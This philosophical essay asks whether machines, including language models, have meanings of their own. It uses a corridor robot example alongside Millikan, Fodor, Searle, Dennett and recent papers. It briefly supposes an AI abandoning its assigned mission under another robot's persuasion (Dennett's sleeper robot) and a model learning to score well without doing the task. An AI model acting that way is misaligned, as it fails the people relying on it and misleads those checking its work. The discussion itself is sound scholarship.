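### Frog food, or something small and dark?

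A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies or other food. If an experimenter rolls a small black pellet past it, the frog will try to catch that too. Is the frog making a mistake?

According to Millikan, a frog's visual signal means that there is frog food here now. This is because the frog's prey-catching system uses the signal, and catching things helped ancestral frogs only when the things were food. If a pellet triggers the signal, the signal is false.

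Karen Neander argued instead that a signal from the senses represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to. A frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. They respond to a certain look, so the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. This is true of the pellet, but the signal can still be false, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

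Neander also explained why the signal isn't about the light that reaches the frog's eye. Natural selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Similarly, the sensor responds to light as a means of responding to the gate, so a 1 in the gate register means that the gate is open, which is the first meaning in the table. Under Neander's version, the register would be wrong in the sun and right about the glass, although the robot would get stuck in both cases.

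Each theory has awkward consequences. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that develop an inner state that responds to red. They enjoy the state and climb a hill each morning to look for red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that live in the valley. Natural selection favours the state only because it saves the kimu from the snorf. Millikan's theory then implies that the state means "no snorf here" and that the kimu never represent red at all. But the kimu would also approach a red flag planted among the snorf, which suggests that the state does represent red.

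Others object that Millikan's contents are too specific, since a frog benefits only from flies that carry no disease and have no crow beside them. Millikan replied that signalling such things is not the function of the frog's eyes, because the eyes have no access to signs of them. Neander's theory was made for the senses and is hard to extend to thoughts about tomorrow, since tomorrow does not cause those thoughts.

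Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that no proposed solution to this problem is convincing. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a discussion among philosophers, Frances Egan says that none of the theories based on information or function picks out contents as precise as those we usually ascribe to people. Karl Bergman replies that this is acceptable in simple cases like the frog's, because the uncertainty is limited and resembles ordinary vagueness.

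Bergman's reply seems right for the corridor robot. Someone judging the robot needs to know whether the register can be wrong, and on the sunny afternoon it is wrong on both Millikan's and Neander's accounts. Millikan and Neander disagree about the glass, but a robot this simple may not distinguish an open gate from a passable one. It might begin to if it had a second register for obstacles. It would have to use the first register to decide whether to look for a lever and the second to decide whether to turn back.

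### Fodor's theory without history

Fodor wanted to explain error without appealing to functions. He noticed that mistakes depend on correct uses. Foxes cause thoughts of dogs only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause thoughts of dogs if foxes did not. On his theory of *asymmetric dependence*, a symbol "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. if anything else causes "X"s, its doing so depends on Xs causing "X"s, and not the other way round;
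3. this dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the law about Xs would immediately break the others.

The third condition deals with Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because it once salivated at food. Without that condition, the theory might imply that salivation means food. The theory also addresses the disjunction problem. If dogs stopped causing the symbol, foxes would stop too, so the law linking "dog or fox" to the symbol is not the basic one.

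The gate register is a useful test because an engineer can break each connection. If the engineer turns off the lamp, an open gate no longer sets the register to 1, but the sun still does, so the sun's effect does not depend on the gate's. Both effects depend on a third law, that light on the cell sets the register to 1. If the engineer cuts the wire from the cell, this law fails and so do both effects. By Fodor's conditions, then, the register seems to mean that light is falling on the cell, and the robot pushing at the gate is not in error.

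The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for a symbol that dogs can cause only by producing one particular image on the retina. Letting dogs cause the symbol in many ways doesn't clearly help, because there may then be no single law on which all the others depend. Microelectrodes in the brain are a further problem because they could presumably trigger the symbol even if dogs couldn't.

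Critics also ask *why* foxes should cause the symbol only because dogs do. The obvious explanation, that the symbol means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, assumes the meaning that the theory is supposed to explain. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor cannot just describe hypothetical cases that satisfy his conditions, because we have to check whether the laws depend on one another in this way in actual thinkers. In the robot, at least, the laws do not depend on one another in this way.

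### Swampman

Theories that base content on history have a problem that Fodor's avoids. Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, behaves like Davidson, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing. If content depends on functions, and functions depend on history, then Swampman has no beliefs about anything, which many people find hard to accept.

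Neander, defending these theories, suggested that our intuition about Swampman comes from a habit. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so we assign functions on sight, and the habit misleads us when something intricate has no such history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* makes a similar point about the saying that whatever looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck. The saying is good advice because nothing is likely to pass all these tests without being a duck, but Swampman is an unlikely case of something that passes such tests without being what it appears to be.

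Millikan and Neander also compare content with water. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but there could be no such thing, because water *is* H₂O. If having beliefs is a matter of history, as being somebody's offspring is, a Swampman with beliefs may be just as impossible, however easily we imagine one. David Papineau, by contrast, is willing to grant that Swampman would have beliefs, because he takes his theory to describe what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics doubt that he can claim to explain what beliefs are while allowing beliefs of another kind.

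The objection has more force if Swampman is conscious. If it seems to him that something red is in front of him, he apparently has a state about something red. Some defenders deny that consciousness depends only on a creature's present physical make-up, and others deny that consciousness requires states that are about things.

Another option is to define functions without appealing to history. On Bence Nanay's account, roughly, a part has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to its owner's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. This account also has critics, but it has a practical appeal for machines, because an engineer can test what would help a robot even if the records of its construction or training are missing.

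Copying a trained network to a new computer does not create a Swampman, because the copy's weights still come from training, by way of the original. A closer parallel would be a network whose random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained one. This is so unlikely that what the history theories imply about it has little practical importance, though it still bears on whether they explain content correctly.

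### Does training give a network's states functions?

Butlin argues that learning from feedback can create functions, just as natural selection does. Selection preserves traits whose effects help organisms reproduce, and training preserves combinations of weights whose outputs lead to the right feedback. In both cases, a feature persists because of what it does. But Butlin distinguishes functions from *goals*, and argues that only some kinds of training produce goals.

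In *supervised learning*, the system receives the correct answer after each attempt. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories this way. After training, some pattern of activity inside it presumably correlates with pictures of pandas and leads to the output "panda", because similar patterns led to correct answers during training. This meets Dretske's three conditions. But AlexNet's outputs have no effect on the images it sees next, so it cannot learn to produce an output in order to bring about something later. Butlin concludes that AlexNet's parts have functions, but that AlexNet has no goals and is not an agent.

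Reinforcement learning gives the system only a score, and each action affects what happens next. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of how much reward will follow from each action in each state. After every move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γ* × Q(new state, best action there) − Q(old state, action taken)

where *R* is the reward just received and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that a corridor robot learns in this way, with the gate register as part of its state. All its estimates begin at 0, the discount is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards its new value. If the gate is open and the robot happens to walk to the charger four times, its estimates for "right" when the register holds 1 are:

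| After run | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | Cell 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

The credit for charging spreads back one cell on each run. None of it reaches "right" in cell 6 when the register holds 0, because pushing at a closed gate never leads to the charger. So the register comes to control the robot's move because it has tracked the gate, and this time no engineer made the connection. The learning rule also lets this robot adjust after a failed push, which the chooser robot could not do on the sunny afternoon. When this robot pushes and stays in cell 6, the error is 0.9 × 0.46 − 0.46, or about −0.05, so its estimate for pushing begins to fall.

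The learning robot stores scores for its moves and does not predict where they lead, so a machine can have a state that is about the gate without choosing by ranking predicted outcomes. Conversely, Butlin denies that a planner is an agent if a programmer supplied its model of the world, which would exclude the chooser robot. Dretske and Butlin are stricter about this than Nicholas Shea, who accepts functions that come from design as well as from selection and learning. If Shea is right, the chooser's register can be wrong about the gate, though one may still ask whether a function given by somebody else makes the meaning the robot's own.

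### Words about the world

Language models raise the problem in a harder form, because most of their training consists of predicting the next word in a text. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could come to stand for things in the world when the computer only relates them to other symbols. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Searle's Chinese room had raised a similar doubt about whether a computer could understand. In 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière restated the problem for the lists of numbers, or vectors, that language models use in place of symbols.

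Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports a solution with two conditions. A state must have the right causal link to what it is about, and the system must have a function that involves the world. Its proponents think language models meet the first condition through the texts that people write. We can think about Aristotle even though our own link to him runs entirely through texts and testimony.

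The second condition is harder to meet. Butlin argued in 2021 that training a model to predict words gives it only functions that concern words. Mollo and Millière largely accept this for models that have had no other training, but suggest that later training can add functions that involve the world. If human raters reward true answers, for example, the model's states may acquire the function of matching the facts. They also suggest that a model could pick up a standard of correctness from examples in a prompt, or from records of games such as tic-tac-toe.

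Grindrod finds it odd that reinforcement learning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content, since models like GPT-3 were already impressive without it. This isn't a strong objection to a history-based theory, which ties content to what training selected for, because impressive performance can come from training that selected for something else. Later models such as o3 have also had far more reinforcement learning than the ones Grindrod discusses.

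A better objection repeats the frog's problem. Human raters reward answers that *seem* true to them, so training favours states that track the raters' opinions at least as much as states that track the facts. Only cases in which those opinions differ from the facts could show which function a state has. Rewards that come from running a program or playing a game to its end don't depend on the raters' opinions, though a model may still learn to score well without doing the task.

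Grindrod thinks the words a language model produces can have meaning even if none of its internal states do. Millikan's theory applies to words as well as beliefs. People keep using a word because it does something useful for both speakers and listeners, and a language model reproduces the word because of that history, unlike an ant whose trail happens to spell out a sentence. Grindrod also borrows the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between people who know a thing directly and supply information about it, and people who use its name only by drawing on that information. Language models would belong to the second group.

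This account plausibly explains why a reader can learn something about Birmingham from a chatbot. But it makes the meaning of the words depend on a language that already existed, and it leaves open whether the model has a belief about Birmingham.

### When is a state inside a network a belief?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined two methods for reading a language model's beliefs from its internal activity and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. For instance, probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did badly on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann left open the possibility that language models have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text, just as it might help an animal survive.

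In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it is generally right about matters on which the model has good information.
- *Coherence*: it fits together logically, so that the model does not treat both a statement and its negation as true.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
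- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output.

The gate register satisfies accuracy and use. Coherence and uniformity hardly apply to a single bit, so the register at best only slightly resembles a belief, even if it is about the gate. The four conditions also leave open what gives a state its content. When a probe classifies states as "true" or "false", those labels usually come from the researchers.

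An experiment with the board game Othello comes close to testing a network the way an engineer could test the register. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to continue lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity so that one disc appeared to have changed colour, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. It did so even for boards that no legal game could produce, so it could not have memorised them.

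Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe worked if it classified discs as "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of "black" and "white". Millikan's theory would lead one to expect this, since the network predicts moves for each player in turn and the legal moves depend on whose discs are whose. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and reported that the models learned very similar features of the board.

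A list of moves fixes where every disc must be, so the network's state can either match that position or fail to match it. After the researchers intervened, the state no longer matched, and the network chose moves that suited a position the listed moves had not produced, much as the robot pushed at the gate. The experiment does not show that a language model can represent tables or cities, because there was no physical board for the network's states to be about.

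## Is the machine's meaning its own or borrowed?

An engineer drew the chooser robot's map, connected the gate register to it, and picked the numbers 10, 6 and 0. Someone might say that even if the register can be wrong about the gate, it is wrong only by the engineer's standards, as a misprint in a timetable is wrong by the railway's. The robot's meaning would then be borrowed from the engineer. John Searle made the best-known argument for this view.

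### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could use stored general information about restaurants to answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, which the story doesn't mention. Supporters of what Searle called *strong AI* held that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand stories. Searle had no objection to *weak AI*, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

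Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. Using the rules, he identifies the symbols entirely by their shape and passes out others in response. The people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the rules "the program", and the symbols he passes out "answers". With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers English questions about English stories. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

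The argument runs as follows:

1. A program consists of operations on symbols, defined only by the symbols' shapes.
2. Someone could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese and still not understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding or for any other kind of intentionality.
4. Certain processes in brains are enough for intentionality.
5. So brains do not produce intentionality just by running a program.
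6. Anything else that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.
7. So nobody can create intentionality just by designing a program.

Searle considers line 4 an empirical fact and line 6 a trivial consequence of it. Line 6 is trivial only if "equal" means "also able to produce intentionality", and in that sense line 6 doesn't imply that a thinking machine needs neurons. The step from line 2 to line 3 also needs the assumption that if running the program produced an understanding of Chinese, the person running it would be the one who understood.

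Searle denies only that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He thinks a machine obviously can think, because people are machines that think. In his view, a manufactured machine could think if it duplicated the causes of thought in the brain, and it might do so with a quite different chemistry. He even allows that a digital computer can think, in the sense that brains can be described as running programs and so count as digital computers.

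This argument does not depend on determinism. If the rules sometimes told Searle to roll dice before picking a symbol, he still would not understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument's wider target is functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

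Searle had presented the example to several AI researchers, who gave various replies. According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

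A defender of the systems reply might say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that a stomach also processes information at some level of description, so the systems reply seems to imply that stomachs understand things.

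Searle's first answer to the systems reply is not decisive, because a process that a person carries out can have features that the person lacks. Someone could work through a chess program by hand, with the moves coded as strings of digits, and win without knowing that the game was chess. The process would be a search for checkmate, even though the person wasn't looking for one. But this shows only that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out understanding in the system. A defender of the systems reply still needs a reason, besides the system's right answers, to think that it understands.

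The *robot reply* is closer to the corridor case. It proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle pointed out that anyone who proposes this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of his Chinese symbols come from the camera and others move the limbs, but he doesn't know this.

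Suppose Searle sits inside the chooser robot and does its ranking by hand. One symbol reaches him when light falls on the gate sensor and another when it doesn't. He follows his rules and passes out a symbol that turns the wheels left. He doesn't know there is a gate, and he doesn't intend to fetch any oil. Searle would conclude that the robot has no intentional states and moves as its wiring and program make it move.

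This conclusion goes further than the example supports. On theories that explain content by function and history, the incoming symbol can be about the gate because of what it responds to and how the rest of the robot uses it. No part of the robot has to know this, just as no cell in a frog's eye has to know about flies. On these theories, as on Searle's view, a program alone is not enough to give symbols meaning. The theories add causal connections and a history, and the disagreement is over whether those additions are sufficient.

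### Simulated brains and simulated storms

In the *brain simulator reply*, the program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing the same with water pipes, opening and closing valves so that each connection corresponds to a synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the formal structure of the firings but not the brain's power to produce intentional states, just as a simulation of lactation produces no milk.

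The strength of this comparison depends on what kind of thing understanding is. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a computer that simulates an adding machine produces real sums. If understanding is like milk, the material matters, but if it is like addition, the right organisation may be enough. Searle assumes that the material matters and calls intentionality a biological phenomenon, but he doesn't identify what about neurons produces it.

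In the *combination reply*, a robot with a simulated brain behaves just like a person. Searle agreed that people who knew nothing more about the robot would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to it, but he would stop doing so if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He thought we attribute intentionality to dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours.

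Searle thought two further replies missed the point. The first was that we know other people's minds only by their behaviour, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. The second was that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal powers thinking requires. Searle objected only that this gives up the claim that thinking is computation.

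### Original and derived meaning

In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) describes a computer as an automatic formal system, meaning a device that manipulates tokens according to rules. Only the tokens, positions and moves matter in a formal system. One could play peg solitaire with marbles, or with helicopters on a large enough board. It is formally the same game as one in which players move 33 dominoes between two baskets. Algebra is also formal, although its symbols usually stand for something. What they stand for depends on their relation to the outside world, which is not part of the rules for moving them.

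Haugeland distinguished original meaning, which comes from the state itself, from derived meaning, which comes from the people who use it. In these terms, Searle thinks computers have only derived meaning. He wrote that their apparent intentionality is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". He similarly argued that we say a door "knows" when to open because tools extend our purposes, so we naturally describe them as if they had purposes too.

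### The coin tester in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argues that human meaning has the same status as a machine's. His first example is the coin tester in an American drinks machine, which he calls a *two-bitser* ("two bits" is slang for a quarter). A quarter puts the two-bitser into a state, Q, and it accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q. We call this a mistake only because the owners want quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a detector of quarters alone rather than of quarters and certain discs.

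Suppose somebody ships the two-bitser to Panama. According to a coin dealer Dennett consulted, standard vending machines cannot distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984. The unmodified two-bitser therefore accepts quarter-balboas by going into the same physical state it enters for US quarters. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the device for this job, that state now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and a US quarter would be the fraud. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing until somebody sees a use for the device.

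Most philosophers regard talk of a vending machine's mistakes as a figure of speech. Dennett thinks the same is true of people. Suppose that Jones, who has seen many horses, travels to a planet of "schmorses", which only an expert could tell from horses. When he first sees one, does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about which belief he has. Dennett thinks there need not be one, beyond what we can work out from the functions of his inner states.

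### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's other example is a person who wants to be alive in the year 2401 and plans to spend the time until then asleep in a refrigerated capsule. A fixed building could not move if somebody wanted to put a road through it, so the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant mobile robot. The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and make its own plans, since the sleeper will not be awake to guide it. It may meet other robots with similar missions and have to compete or ally with them. It will develop secondary goals, some of which may turn out badly for the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

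If no artefact can have original intentionality, this robot's intentionality derives entirely from its job of protecting the sleeper. But Dennett compares the robot with living things, which Richard Dawkins describes as "survival machines" for their genes. We exist because bodies and brains like ours helped to preserve genes, even though we can now ignore that purpose and pursue others. So if the robot's intentionality is derived because somebody designed it to preserve something else, ours is derived too.

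Dennett acknowledges the awkward consequence that our real intentionality would come from genes, which have no thoughts and so have intentionality only in a manner of speaking. He answers that natural selection can favour a feature for one reason and not another without representing any reasons. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. This is enough to give a heart a function and, in Dennett's view, to give an inner state a meaning. He accepts that such meanings will sometimes be indeterminate and that people have no guaranteed insight into their own.

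### Does this remove the distinction?

Dennett's argument works well against the view that having a designer makes a meaning borrowed, but less well against the distinction between original and borrowed meaning. Original intentionality is aboutness that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation or use. Natural selection is a mindless process with no meanings of its own, so if it gave our states their meanings, those meanings are original by this definition. Dennett shows that original meaning can come from a mindless source, which leaves open whether a machine's training could be another such source.

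His two examples also differ in how they depend on their owners, and the difference matters. The meaning of the two-bitser's state always depends on its owners and changes when they change their minds. The robot does not depend on its owner in this way. Suppose the refrigeration fails in the fiftieth year and the sleeper dies without the robot detecting it. The robot goes on looking for energy and avoiding cliffs. If a shadow triggers its cliff detector, it makes a needless detour, which is a mistake by the standards of its own navigation, even though no living person is relying on it.

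So the distinction survives, but it separates states whose meaning depends on continuing interpretation, such as the words in an encyclopedia, from states that guide the system they are in. It doesn't separate what people make from what is born. The chooser robot's register belongs mostly with the second group, because it would still turn the robot round at the closed gate if everyone who knew its purpose disappeared. But an engineer who was thinking about gates gave it that function, so anyone who holds that a designed function is always borrowed from its designer can still call the register's meaning borrowed.

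### Whose goals are they?

The same worry arises about what the robot wants. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes a distinction between original and derived *agency*. On the sceptic's view, a Mars rover's actions only extend the agency of the people who built it, even when it surprises them. Berkich examines an argument that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker gave in 1981 for the conclusion that computers cannot act:

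1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines cannot have such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

The second step came from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do A is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do A". The word "I" matters because no description can replace it. Oedipus, for example, can demand that somebody find the killer of Laius without realising that he is demanding his own capture. For the third step, Baker argued that machines only transform discrete inputs according to rules, and that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person thought. This argument comes closer than Searle's to making determinism the obstacle, although Baker objects to the machine's reliance on rules, not to there being only one possible future.

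Berkich disputes the second step rather than the third, because denying the third would require a solution to the problem of consciousness. On Donald Davidson's account, an agent does one thing with the intention of doing another if the agent has a favourable attitude towards the second, believes that the first will achieve it, and this attitude and belief cause the action in the right way. Suppose Smith boards a plane marked "London" in order to fly to England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England without Smith's noticing. Smith reaches England as he intended, but only by accident.

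Davidson's account doesn't mention the thought "I". The agent has to believe *of itself* that the action will achieve the result, but Berkich argues that this requires only that it represent itself, not that it be self-conscious. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time he needed to get away. Baker later accepted something similar, distinguishing a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants and dogs have, from a robust one that only persons have. A dog digging up its bone acts from its own point of view without having any concept of itself.

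The chooser robot represents itself in this modest sense. Its map records which cell it is in, and its predictions are about where *it* will end up. So the lack of a first-person thought doesn't seem to prevent it from having an intention. But Davidson's account requires a real attitude and a real belief, and Searle thinks the robot has neither, so the account cannot convince him.

Another objection, which Rehak raised about current AI systems, is that people set the machine's goals. However, a courier who delivers a parcel on an employer's instructions intends to deliver it, even though the employer chose the destination. So the origin of a goal doesn't determine whose intention it is. The courier accepted the job and could resign, whereas the machine has no other goals that could lead it to refuse, but this seems to be a difference in independence. Young children and dogs didn't choose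 their basic goals either, and we still say that they do things in order to get something.

### Experience, brains and staying alive

Some philosophers would accept everything so far about functions but still deny that the robot's states are really about anything. One reason is that they think aboutness depends on conscious experience. When someone sees a red apple, the experience seems to present the apple without needing interpretation. In later presentations of the Chinese room, Searle focused mainly on consciousness.

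The difficulty with this view is that many beliefs are not conscious. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. A defender can say that this belief is about Paris because it could become conscious, but then the unconscious state gets its aboutness from its connections to other states, which brings the view closer to a theory of causal roles than the defender probably wants.

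If the view is right, whether a machine's meaning is its own depends on whether the machine is conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82% of the professional philosophers in a 2020 survey rejected or leaned against the claim that AI systems of the time were conscious, while about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% probability that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100. These figures measure opinion, and no generally accepted theory of consciousness supports them.

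Searle's *biological naturalism* holds that intentionality requires the brain's causal powers. Freire and colleagues point out that this need not mean rejecting functions altogether, because the relevant functions might depend on physical details that an abstract description leaves out. Nobody knows how much detail matters. Until someone does, a person applying this view can judge a particular machine only by how closely it resembles a brain.

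Other philosophers emphasise metabolism and self-maintenance. A bacterium has to keep taking in food or it falls apart, so sugar is good *for the bacterium* whatever anyone else thinks. The chooser robot runs on a battery and heads for a charger, which seems like a similar need. But if an engineer swaps the two values, the robot will leave the charger for the oil every time and run down. Running down doesn't destroy it either, since somebody can recharge it a year later and it will carry on.

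This is a good reason to doubt that anything matters to the robot. It is a weaker reason to doubt that its register is about the gate, because having something at stake is different from representing something. People can also intend things that do nothing to keep them alive, and some intend to sacrifice themselves. A defender might say that only living things could have developed such intentions, but the sleeper's robot makes this hard to assess. It has to find energy and avoid damage for four centuries, and it is not clear why having metal parts should make that irrelevant.

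### Do language models mean what they say?

Searle's argument reappears in a recent case against language models. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing" agency.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic (that is, original) intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Such agency is a form of free will, in the sense relevant to responsibility.
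4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and this ability.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

The argument depends mostly on line 4, which Keshet supports by contrasting a person with a thermometer. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning. The thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer, because nothing in predicting and sampling tokens amounts to endorsing one answer over another. On this view, reasoning models are no different, because generating intermediate steps and sometimes comparing several solutions is only more predicting and sampling.

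An appendix answers four objections:

| Objection | Keshet's reply |
|---|---|
| We can predict models well by treating them as having beliefs | That is a useful way of modelling them and doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the model |
| Mental states are causal roles, which a model could have | Matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a state meaningful for the system |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | Agreed, but models don't respond to reasons or endorse what they write |
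| Models produce good moral arguments | A model may defend promise-keeping in one conversation and promise-breaking in another, and treat neither as binding |

The third reply shows that Keshet's argument doesn't depend on determinism. Keshet also denies that randomness would help, since an unpredictable output is no more the system's own than a predictable one.

The argument rests partly on training. Keshet says that the training objective encodes patterns of word use and that sampling plays no part until training is over. This describes the first stage of training well, but in reinforcement learning a model trains on answers it has sampled itself. Mollo and Millière suggest that such training can give the model's states functions that involve the world.

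Freire and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that makes a better case about text alone. A very intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and begins to impersonate one of the pair. It fails when a good answer depends on circumstances it could never observe. But models can now also take in images and sounds. Keshet replies that they often neglect these in favour of text. That is a shortcoming of current models and could change.

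The remaining claim is that a model's states have no meaning *for the model*. If this means that the model doesn't use them to guide what it does, experiments like the one with the Othello network are evidence against it. If it means that the model doesn't experience their meaning, the argument depends on consciousness, although Keshet claims to be neutral about what intentionality ultimately is. Keshet's first complaint about the thermometer is that it doesn't experience or understand temperature, which suggests the second reading.

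The thermometer example also makes the choice look simpler than it is. When the sun fell on the corridor robot's gate sensor, nothing malfunctioned, but the register was wrong about the gate. Similarly, Keshet's reply about causal roles covers only inputs and outputs, while functionalists also care about what happens in between. The conclusion about responsibility may still be right, since a dog can intend to dig up a bone without being responsible for the hole.

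### Defining meaning by correct outputs

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines meaning by what a system can get right, without mentioning where the meaning came from. Choi starts with the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room. A Chinese speaker could ask the room to multiply any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so no finite book could list all the answers, and the rulebook must contain a method for working them out. A list would be infeasible even if conversations had a maximum length. Storing a reply to every possible 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would take about 10⁴⁰³ bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

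Choi defines *intelligence density* as

log(number of independent outputs) / length of the system's description

On this definition, a system *knows* a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. A table that grows with every new answer only memorises. The definition gives a sensible result in the corridor, where each extra gate doubles the table robot's list but adds only one entry to the chooser robot's map.

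Choi then argues that meaning within a given domain is simply selecting and ordering operations so that they produce correct outputs. If so, the right syntax is enough for semantics wherever somebody can specify what counts as correct. Choi excludes meaning that involves conscious experience and leaves the origin of intentionality to a companion work on understanding.

The rulebook argument convincingly shows that the room contains something much more interesting than Searle's talk of squiggles suggests, but Searle allowed the rulebook to be any program, including one that works things out. Choi's account of meaning still faces the question of whether the meaning is borrowed, because an output is correct only relative to a domain. As Choi notes, 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some number systems. Similarly, accepting a balboa is correct in Panama and incorrect in the United States. If people have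 to specify the domain, they also supply the standard of correctness, which is what Searle meant by derived meaning.

### What evidence could decide?

List, drawing on earlier work, suggests that observation and experiment can largely settle whether an AI system believes anything. This is true on some of these views but much less clear on others. The learning robot, whose gate register came to control its wheels through rewarded trips, is a useful case because the views differ on it.

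| What makes a meaning the system's own | Is the learning robot's meaning its own? | Evidence that would bear on this |
|---|---|---|
| A function that comes from selection or learning | Yes | How the state came to control behaviour |
| Conscious experience | Only if the robot is conscious | A well-supported theory of consciousness |
| The brain's causal powers | Probably not | Which processes in brains produce understanding |
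| Self-maintenance | No | Whether the system has to keep itself in existence |

Behaviour cannot decide between the rows, because Searle already granted that the robot in the combination reply behaves exactly like a human. Finding information inside a system cannot decide between them either. Freire and colleagues warn that two networks can organise their internal states in similar ways while responding to different properties of their inputs.

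An experiment can show whether a state depends on its users for its meaning. Suppose somebody moves the lamp in the corridor so that it shines on the sensor only when the gate is closed. The chooser robot will now push at the closed gate and turn away from the open one until an engineer rewires it. The learning robot will also do badly at first. But if it sometimes tries a move at random, it will get no charge by pushing when the register holds 1 and will sometimes get a charge by going right when the register holds 0. Its estimates will change until it goes through the gate when the register holds 0. Its own successes and failures are enough to give the register a new meaning, without anyone playing the part that the franchise holder played for the two-bitser. Its designer still decided that a charge counts as success, so the experiment is better evidence that the register's meaning is the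 robot's own than that its goal is.

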